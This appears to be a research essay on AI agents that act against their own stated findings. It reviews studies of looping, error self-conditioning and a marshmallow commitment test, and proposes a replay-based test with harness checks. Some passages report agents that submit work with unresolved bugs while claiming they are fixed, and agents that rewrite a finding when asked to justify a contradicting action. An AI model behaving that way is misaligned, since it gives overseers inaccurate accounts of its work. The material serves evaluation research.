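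A second test addresses findings more directly. At 150 points where an agent had looped, the researchers replaced the record with a one-line statement of what the agent had done and what the result was. The agent repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with this statement, 15.3% with the original record and 43.3% with neither. The statement therefore reduced repetition almost as much as the original record did. The agent still repeated the call about one time in six despite the statement, but the researchers had selected these points because the agent had gone wrong there. The researchers also wrote the statement themselves, so repeating the call does not strictly count as acting against a conclusion the agent had stated.

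The two studies probably reach different results because their tasks need memory to different degrees. In the maze, the agent receives its position at every step. In CodeGym, an agent that forgets a call may be unable to tell that it already made it. Another difference is that Wan and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness, whereas Chen and colleagues' main runs always took the most probable token. Under the latter setting, an agent whose shortened context resembles an earlier one is likely to make the same choice again, as happened when Gumaan deleted failed attempts.

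Agents still looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history. In 25.2% of the summarised runs, they repeated a call even though its exact text was still in the context. Listing the agent's past actions in the summary did not clearly help, as 52.0% to 62.7% of those runs contained a loop, depending on the version of the list.

Loops also became more common in three Gemini models when the harness summarised their history. The largest increase was in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where loops were 2.9 times as common. The true effect is probably smaller, because the full-history group includes all runs while the summarised group includes only runs that grew long enough to need a summary, and longer runs have more chances to contain a loop.

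*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Summarising reduced the share of runs with loops from 26.7% to 24.5% for one model and from 13.7% to 9.6% for another. The researchers also measured entropy, which is how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. In agents that later looped, entropy began to fall tens or hundreds of turns before the loop, which means their actions were becoming more predictable. A summary may help an agent whose actions have become repetitive but harm one that still needs the details the summary removes.

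Repetition was associated with failure in Chen and colleagues' runs, but stopping it did not always help. They trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its next different, non-looping action to the looping one. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. At points where it had previously looped, the trained agent ended the task in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%, so early answers had replaced some of the loops. The same method helped Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

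### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A long history often contains errors, and these may make further errors more likely even when the agent doesn't repeat any particular action. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required almost no planning. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

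The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the total should be 40, but the model wrote 41. If the next word is worth −8, 33 counts as correct for that turn.

If a model had the same chance p of getting every turn right, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake would be pᵗ. The number of turns at which this chance falls to s would be:

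H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on every turn has an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns, as it would at a constant accuracy of about 95.5%. The models' accuracy on individual turns was not constant, but declined as the task went on.

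The decline could come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models could generally complete more turns, but the errors affected them no less than smaller models.

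Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. This is consistent with the file-lock experiment, where reasoning at the current turn prevented most violations.

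Reasoning models could also add up far more words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A single-turn task has no earlier turns with mistakes, so these figures measure how much work reasoning allows a model to do, not how well it resists the influence of earlier mistakes.

A model that adds correctly to a wrong total is acting on its own earlier result. A model that adds incorrectly comes closer to acting against a stated conclusion, because its answer doesn't follow from the total and the word's number, which are both in its context. But this is a calculation error, since the model didn't conclude that the total should be 33 and then write 35.

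Self-conditioning could still matter once an agent has acted against a finding. Its history would then contain an example of it ignoring what it had written, and it might repeat the pattern. This would explain why such actions come in clusters, if they do, but not why the first one happens. The agent in the first section that logged itself out had made no visible mistake before that click. A long history is also an unlikely explanation, because the click was only the agent's fourth action.

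### Twenty chances to take a reward

An agent may also follow a course for many steps and then abandon it. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) studied this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* with a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Their agent had 20 steps, and at each one it had to write either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run, and an agent that waited until the end received two marshmallows.

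The researchers ran the test 84,540 times with models from eight families. They varied whether agents could see what others had done, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what character they played, such as a child who craved marshmallows.

A survival curve shows how many agents are still waiting after each step. It is built from the hazard, the share of the agents still waiting that give in at a particular step. If h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on, the share still waiting after step t is:

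S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 agents eat at the first step, a hazard of 6%. If 47 of the remaining 940 eat at the second, the hazard is 5%, and the share still waiting is 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89%. Two groups can finish with the same share of successful agents but have very different curves if most failures happen at the start in one group and near the end in the other.

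At the first step, 6.2% of agents ate, and 17.6% had eaten by the end. After the first step, an average of about 0.7% of the remaining agents ate at each step. For most models, then, a longer history did not steadily weaken the decision to wait. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, however, this rate rose again over the last few steps.

The low hazard after the first step could come from imitation, since an agent that has written "I wait" ten times has ten examples to follow. It could also come from selection, if the agents most inclined to eat did so early and those that remained were more inclined to wait. The survival curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

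Eating also may not be a failure to keep a commitment. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating at a given step by 8.65, and when the researchers removed the characters, nearly all agents waited to the end. An agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows may be playing its part well when it eats one. The test did not require agents to say at the start that waiting was the right choice, so an agent that ate may not have contradicted anything it had stated.

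### Whether more reasoning brings more contradiction

Bogdanov and colleagues looked for contradictions in the text agents wrote just before they ate. Their simple rule flagged any text with both a statement in favour of waiting, such as "better to wait", and one in favour of eating, such as "I'll eat". It flagged 0.8% of texts from agents that ate early, 2.1% from those that ate in the middle of the run and 2.8% from those that ate late.

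In some of the flagged texts, the agent may have acted against its own conclusion, for example by writing "I should wait" and then eating without giving a reason to change its mind. But an agent might also write, "It is usually better to wait, but the second marshmallow isn't worth another ten minutes, so I'll eat." That agent has weighed two considerations and acted on the result. The rule does not distinguish between these cases. It also covers only the final text, so it would miss an agent that argued for waiting at step 12 and ate without comment at step 13.

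The rise from 0.8% to 2.8% may be due more to the mix of models than to the passage of time. Devstral-Small, one of the two models that tended to give in late, had a contradiction rate of 4.6%, while no other model exceeded 1.5%. It supplied about 9% of the texts but nearly a third of the contradictions. If agents that ate late were more often Devstral agents, the overall rate would rise even if no model became less consistent over time. Ruling this out would require comparing early and late rates within each model.

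The paper also claims that agents that reasoned more contradicted themselves more. To measure reasoning, Bogdanov and colleagues counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words of text. They then divided the texts into four groups of nearly equal size:

| Reasoning words per 100 words | Texts with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.43% |
| Second group | 1.54% |
| Third group | 1.15% |
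| Most | 1.89% |

The correlation between the two measures was 0.040, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The result is statistically significant, but with 13,780 texts even a very weak relationship would be. The correlation is low partly because contradictions are rare. Only about 1.3% of texts contain one, so the correlation could not exceed roughly 0.19 even if every contradiction came from the texts with the most reasoning words. The contradiction rate in the top group is more than four times that in the bottom group, so there does seem to be some relationship.

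The bigger problem is that "but", "however" and "although" count as signs of reasoning, and people also use these words to join opposing statements. "I should wait, but I'll eat now" contains a contradiction under the researchers' rule, and because it is so short, its one "but" gives it a very high density of reasoning words. Some of the relationship therefore comes from this overlap between the two measures. Recounting without the contrastive words would show how much of it remains.

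The measure also doesn't capture the amount of reasoning. A long, careful argument can have fewer such words per 100 than a single hesitant sentence, so the results do not support the paper's statement that longer deliberation goes with more contradiction. The study's closest test of extra deliberation was a rule that made some agents question themselves before deciding. The rule raised the odds of eating at a given step by about 10%, but eating shows that an agent gave in, not that it contradicted itself.

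## How to test an agent for it

A tester can stop the agent just after it writes a finding and list the actions that the finding rules out before the agent acts again. This is easier than searching finished texts for contradictions, as the marshmallow researchers did. The test below uses the crashed job as its example. None of the studies described so far ran the whole test, but most of its parts come from them.

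### Saving the decision point

The agent starts job 4127, reads a log that ends in an out-of-memory error, sees that the job is missing from the process list, and writes "Job 4127 has crashed." The tester saves the session at that point, before the agent writes its next tool call.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists what a record must contain before anyone can properly replay a decision: the exact model version, the full input including tool descriptions and memory, the sampling settings, what any monitor could see, the permissions in force, and a way to recreate the environment and the effects of tool calls. A test that generates the next tool call without running it probably doesn't need to recreate the environment.

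The environment matters if the tester also wants to know how the mistake affects the outcome of the task. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the harness resets the environment to its state just before a chosen step, runs a different action there and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent completes the task. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts both sides of a comparison from identical copies of the agent's context and files. For the crashed job, such a replay would show whether the pointless check only delays the crash report by half an hour or leaves the user without results.

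The tester should save the exact text the model receives, after the harness and the chat template have processed it, and count a decision point only if that text contains the finding. Of those points, the tester should keep every one where the agent flatly stated that a job had crashed, whatever it did next. Keeping only the points where the agent went wrong would produce a high failure rate with no bearing on ordinary use.

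### Listing the contradicting actions in advance

The context must settle what to do, which is the sufficiency condition from the benchmark of factual probes. Here the instructions could state that nothing on the server restarts jobs automatically, and they should contain no standing order for status checks. The tester then sorts the possible next calls before generating any:

| Next call | Class |
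|---|---|
| Schedule a check on the job, or wait and read the same log again | Contradicts the finding |
| Tell the user that the job is still running | Contradicts the finding |
| List the processes again at once, or search the log for the cause | Neutral |
| Restart the job, or report the crash | Fits the finding |
| Anything else | A person decides, without knowing which version of the context the agent had |

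An agent may make a neutral call before it schedules the pointless check. If neutral calls are common, the tester can run each replay for a few more steps on a copy of the server and score the first call that isn't neutral.

A program can do most of the scoring if the agent records its findings in a fixed form. The harness could offer a tool with fields for the subject ("job 4127"), the state ("crashed") and the evidence ("last line of the log; absent from the process list"). The next action is already a tool call, so the program only has to compare the finding and the action with the table. Another field for the agent's decision, such as "report the crash", would let the program check whether the agent did what it had decided to do.

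If the model reasons before the call, it may abandon its finding in that reasoning, for instance by writing that the process list could be out of date. Testers should read the reasoning behind every contradicting call and count these cases separately, because abandoning a finding is a different fault from acting against one the model has not abandoned.

### Matched branches

The tester now generates the next action from several versions of the saved context, which are the same except for one change:

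- **Finding present.** The context stays as it was.
- **Finding absent.** A true finding about something else, such as free disk space, takes the place of the finding about the job. The log and the process list stay.
- **Opposite finding.** The log, the process list and the finding all show a running job.
- **Finding overturned.** The original finding stays, and a new message reports that an operator has just restarted the job.

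The branch with the opposite finding also needs new evidence to match it. If the agent's note said "running" while the log still showed a crash, the agent could sensibly run a check to resolve the conflict.

Replacing the finding with an unrelated one keeps the length the same, but the replacement could also affect the choice. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* measured such side effects by editing one observation in simulated household tasks. Three of the systems changed their choice after 91% to 96% of edits that made a different action correct. OpenAI Decisions, a service that picks from a list of options, changed its choice after 64% of those edits, but also after 20% of edits that should have made no difference. A tester can estimate this instability by swapping in a second unrelated finding and counting how often the action changes.

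A factual probe goes in a branch of its own. *Computation, Not Memory* added a question about a file's lock to the saved context, wrote the opening words of the answer and compared the model's probabilities for the two possible next words. For the job, the opening would be "Job 4127 is currently", and the score would be:

s = log p(crashed) − log p(running)

A positive score means the model gives "crashed" a higher probability than "running". If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is log 18, or about 2.9. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can sample answers and count how often each word appears.

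The probe must stay out of the branch that generates the action, because the question itself can change what the agent does. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* listed its factual questions before the choice of action, without answers, accuracy rose by up to 5.4 percentage points. An effect of that size could hide a contradiction rate of 3%.

The tester can also ask the agent about what follows from the finding, for example, "If nobody restarts job 4127, could a check in thirty minutes show anything new?" An agent may know that the job has crashed without having worked out that a later check will show nothing new unless someone restarts it.

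### Matching results to causes

The table gives four invented sets of results. Each figure is the share of samples in which the agent scheduled a check.

| Finding present | Finding absent | Job running | Job restarted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 85% | 70% | The agent usually acts on its finding |
| 25% | 25% | 85% | 70% | The agent responds to the log, and writing the finding adds nothing |
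| 80% | 80% | 85% | 80% | The agent schedules checks whatever it has found |
| 3% | 25% | 85% | 5% | The agent keeps to a finding that has gone out of date |

The difference between the first and last columns is a version of update sensitivity, the measure from the file-lock experiment. An agent that never schedules checks would score perfectly in the first column, so detecting it requires the columns where a check is sensible.

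The probes help explain a result like 80% in every column. If the agent answers that the job is running, it has failed to retrieve its own finding from the context. If it answers "crashed" but expects a later check to show something new, it has retrieved the finding but not inferred what follows from it. If it answers both questions correctly and still schedules the check, the error comes later, and the decision field can show where. If the agent recorded "wait for the job" there, it made a bad decision and carried it out. If it recorded "report the crash", it made a good decision but failed to carry it out.

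As in the benchmark, a correct answer to a probe doesn't prove that the model used the fact when it chose the call. The test also begins after a correct finding, so it can't measure how often the agent misreads the log. To measure that, the tester would save the agent's state before it opens the log, run it repeatedly from there, and count the wrong findings.

### Changing one condition at a time

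Once the basic test works, the tester can look for causes by changing one feature of the history. The obvious one to change is distance, by putting 0, 15 or 100 unrelated steps between the finding and the action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, up to 15 irrelevant steps after the decisive observation reduced no competent system's performance by more than three percentage points, so a test that stops at 15 may show no effect. Longer histories reduced performance more when the agent had to remember which places it had already searched. JEV's accuracy in those states fell from 72% to 48% once the history passed seven steps. To separate the effect of distance from that of total length, the tester can put the same unrelated steps before the finding in one version and after it in another.

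An earlier plan may also influence what the agent does, since plans strongly influenced actions in the file-lock task. To test this, one version of the history could contain the agent's own early plan to "start the job, check it every thirty minutes and collect the results", and another could contain a plan of similar length without the checks. The plan has to come from the agent because an instruction from the user would give the check a purpose. To test whether the agent is imitating its earlier checks, testers could include 0, 3, 6 or 20 of them in the history, all made while the job was running.

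User pressure should add urgency without giving an order or any evidence about the job, as in "I really need these results today".

Some models let the tester switch reasoning on and off without changing the model. *Computation, Not Memory* did this and warns that the comparison is between two interfaces, because the amount of computation changes too. It also capped the length of the reasoning, and the model hit the cap on 2.0% to 6.9% of reasoning turns in the main runs. Excluding those turns did not change the results, a check worth making in any test with a cap.

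Keeping or deleting the agent's earlier reasoning is a separate test condition. The finding must also appear in the agent's reply or its record. Otherwise, deleting the reasoning would delete the finding too, and the test would be the same as the "finding absent" branch.

A tester should try all four combinations of these last two conditions. In the file-lock task, keeping earlier replies greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's violations when it acted without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, violations fell only from 2 to 1 in 400 decisions. A tester who always left reasoning on and varied only what stayed in the context would have concluded that earlier replies hardly matter.

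### From counts to a rate

The main score is:

contradiction rate = contradicting actions / decisions with a live finding

A finding is live if it is in the context and nothing since has overturned it. The rate of actions that contradict a live finding should be reported next to the rate of the same actions in the "finding absent" branch. For example, an agent might schedule a pointless check in 6 of 200 decisions with the finding present. If it does so in 50 of 200 without the finding, writing the finding prevented most of these mistakes, but if the count is still 6, the finding made no measurable difference.

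Testers should also report the number of useful actions, because agents with similar numbers of violations can differ widely in how much work they do. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Qwen3.5-9B broke a lock rule 5 times in 400 decisions when it acted without reasoning but kept all its earlier reasoning in view, and 4 times when it reasoned afresh and kept none. It made only 24 safe moves of log files in the first setup, compared with 67 in the second.

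Six in 200 is 3%, but a second sample of 200 could easily contain three contradictions or ten. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of decisions and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.03 and n = 200, this gives (0.0396 ± 0.0255)/1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. If the agent made no contradicting calls in 200 decisions, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that such calls are impossible, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

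Even a low rate matters over a long run. At 1% per decision, the chance of at least one contradicting action in 200 independent decisions is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The decisions of one agent are unlikely to be independent, though. They share a history, and an agent that has ignored one finding may copy that behavior in later decisions. Some situations are also much harder than others, as the clustered errors in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* suggest.

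If contradictions cluster in a few runs, the share of runs containing one can be far below 87%. Suppose 95% of runs never contain a contradiction, while in the other 5% the agent contradicts itself at one decision in five. The average is still 1% per decision, but only about 5% of runs contain a contradiction. A survival curve, like the one for the marshmallow agents, would show how many runs are still free of contradictions at each point.

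The interval has the same problem. Two hundred samples from one saved point describe that point very well and other crashed jobs hardly at all. A better plan might use 50 different jobs with four samples each, but four samples from one job still carry less information than four from different jobs. If m is the number of samples per job and ρ is the correlation between them, 200 samples are worth roughly:

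200 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With m = 4 and an invented correlation of 0.5, the sample is equivalent to 80 independent decisions, and the interval around 3% widens to about 0.9% to 9.4%.

*Computation, Not Memory* calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rate by resampling whole episodes. A program draws episodes at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the rate. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two branches, the paper takes the difference between them within each episode and randomly reverses the signs of these differences. If the change in the context had no effect, reversed signs would often produce an average as large as the real one.

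### MIRAGE-Bench

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents from saved decision points. It classes an action as hallucinated if the action rests on invented or misread information. One category covers actions unfaithful to the interaction history, such as repeating a completed step or ignoring an earlier result.

For one set of tests, they ran agents on simulated websites, used a program to find repeated actions, and removed cases where the website was at fault. They saved the context after the third and sixth repetitions. For another set, they took the histories of coding agents that had run a test script and submitted their work although the output still showed a problem. They cut these histories off just after the script's output, so that each model had to choose what to do next.

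Each model wrote its reasoning and one action at temperature zero, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored the result. In the repetition tests, an agent scored 2 for noticing the repetition and trying something else, 1 for trying something else without mentioning it, and 0 for repeating the action. In the coding tests, it scored 0 mainly for treating the bug as fixed or finishing early. The table shows how often some of the models scored 0:

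| Model | Repeated actions | Unresolved bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner (incomplete) | 21.3% | 7.0% |

These rates come from places where an agent had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The models are also all at least a year old.

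Few of the failures clearly show an agent acting against its own conclusion. In one coding example, the output still contained rows of zeros, but the agent wrote that every sample now had a non-zero probability and submitted its work. It misread the evidence and acted on that mistaken finding. One of the website examples comes closer. An agent looking for an order wrote that the order was not on the first page of the order history and clicked a link that didn't exist. At the next step, it wrote that the order should be on the first page and clicked the same link to go there. The page presumably hadn't changed, so the agent seems to have dropped its finding without new evidence.

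Often the tested model had not written the finding itself, either. Zhang and colleagues collected histories from a few models and gave the same histories to every model they tested. That makes the comparison between models fair, but when a model continues another model's history, any conclusion it acts against may be the other model's. In the crashed-job test, each model should write its own finding before the tester saves the context.

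Temperature also affected the results. GPT-4o scored 0 in 34.5% of the repetition tests at temperature zero, and in an average of 23.3% over three further runs at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 35.1% to 23.2%, while DeepSeek-chat's rose from 41.7% to 47.1%. The paper gives two different overall rates for GPT-4o at temperature 1, 41.5% and 30.2%. The average across the seven kinds of test is about 29%, so 30.2% is probably correct.

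### What the test can distort

Zhang and colleagues compared their judging models with people on 160 samples. The judges gave the same score as the people 76% to 77% of the time. When o4-mini scored the samples again at temperature 1, its scores matched its earlier ones 82% to 85% of the time. A judge this inconsistent can rank models that fail a third of the time, but it couldn't measure a 3% failure rate. This is the main reason to define the classes of action in advance and have a program compare tool calls.

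The program needs the agent to record its finding, but doing so may make the agent more consistent, as the labelled decision line may have done for the poker agents. A tester can run part of the sample without the recording tool and have people read those transcripts. If the agent contradicts itself more often in those runs, the main result is too favourable.

An agent may also respond differently to an edited history than to a real one. Zhang and colleagues used o4-mini to write new messages into saved web pages, and report that the edits changed less than 1% of a page's structure on average. Even an edit that small could make a model treat the page differently from a real one, since a single odd sentence can stand out. The "finding present" branch needs no edits, so its rate is the most trustworthy. For the other branches, the tester can look for natural cases, such as real jobs that an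 operator restarted, and check whether the agent behaves the same way.

Commercial models can also change during the test. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* repeated 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later, and 3.7% were different. A tester who ran one branch on Monday and another on Friday could mistake such a change for an effect of the finding, so alternating between branches in the same session is safer.

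### Checking before the agent acts

The harness could run the same comparison during real work, checking each call against the agent's findings before executing it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published method, SAVER, which is designed to correct an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory.

SAVER has a model write four lines of reasoning about the same question, each in a different style, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. It selects two that differ in structure and has the model audit them for six kinds of fault, including unjustified inferences, missing assumptions and contradictions. For each fault, the model identifies the step and what would count as fixing it. The model then edits only the faulty steps, and the audit runs again, for up to ten rounds.

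Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six question-answering and fact-checking datasets, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Method | Exactly correct answers | Reasoning with no detected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 43.1% | 36.7% |
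| SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% |
| SAVER without repairs | 44.0% | 33.7% |

The large gain is in the last column, but that measure favors SAVER because the researchers counted faults with the same kind of audit that SAVER uses to remove them. Independent readers might find faults that the audit consistently misses. The answers were slightly better without the repairs, so their improvement over ordinary reasoning probably came from writing and comparing several attempts.

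The paper says SAVER's repeated audits take more compute than a single pass but gives no figures for time or tokens. If each audit and repair takes one model call, two lines of reasoning over ten rounds need up to 40 calls, plus four to write the original attempts. That many calls would be hard to justify before every command in a long session.

SAVER might not stop the scheduled check either. It examines whether each step of the reasoning has support, and "Job 4127 has crashed" is well supported. The error comes after that sentence, when the agent makes the call anyway, and the published tests involve no such calls.

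A much simpler check might be enough for the crashed job. Before scheduling anything, the harness looks up the latest finding about the job. If that finding is "crashed" and no later event has changed it, the harness holds the call back and shows the agent its own finding. This takes almost no compute, but it works only for pairs of findings and actions that someone has listed in advance. The rule-following test in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* offers some support for using code to connect findings to actions. Clef-27B often chose wrongly even when shown its own answers, but a program that applied the rules to those same answers was right every time.

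Where no such list exists, the harness could have a model make the comparison, but only for doubtful calls. In the same test, JEV chose again with its own factual answers whenever its confidence was below 0.7. This raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 93.2% and required a second request in 38% of states. The method depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Gemma-4-31B's average confidence on the benchmark was 98% while its accuracy was 79%, so the same threshold would rarely have triggered a second request.

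When the harness holds back a call, the agent may also change its finding instead of its action, as Mythos 5 usually did when Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. For example, an agent that has to explain why it is checking a dead job could decide that the job might still be alive. The harness should keep the original finding and release the call only if the agent can point to something that has happened since it wrote that finding.
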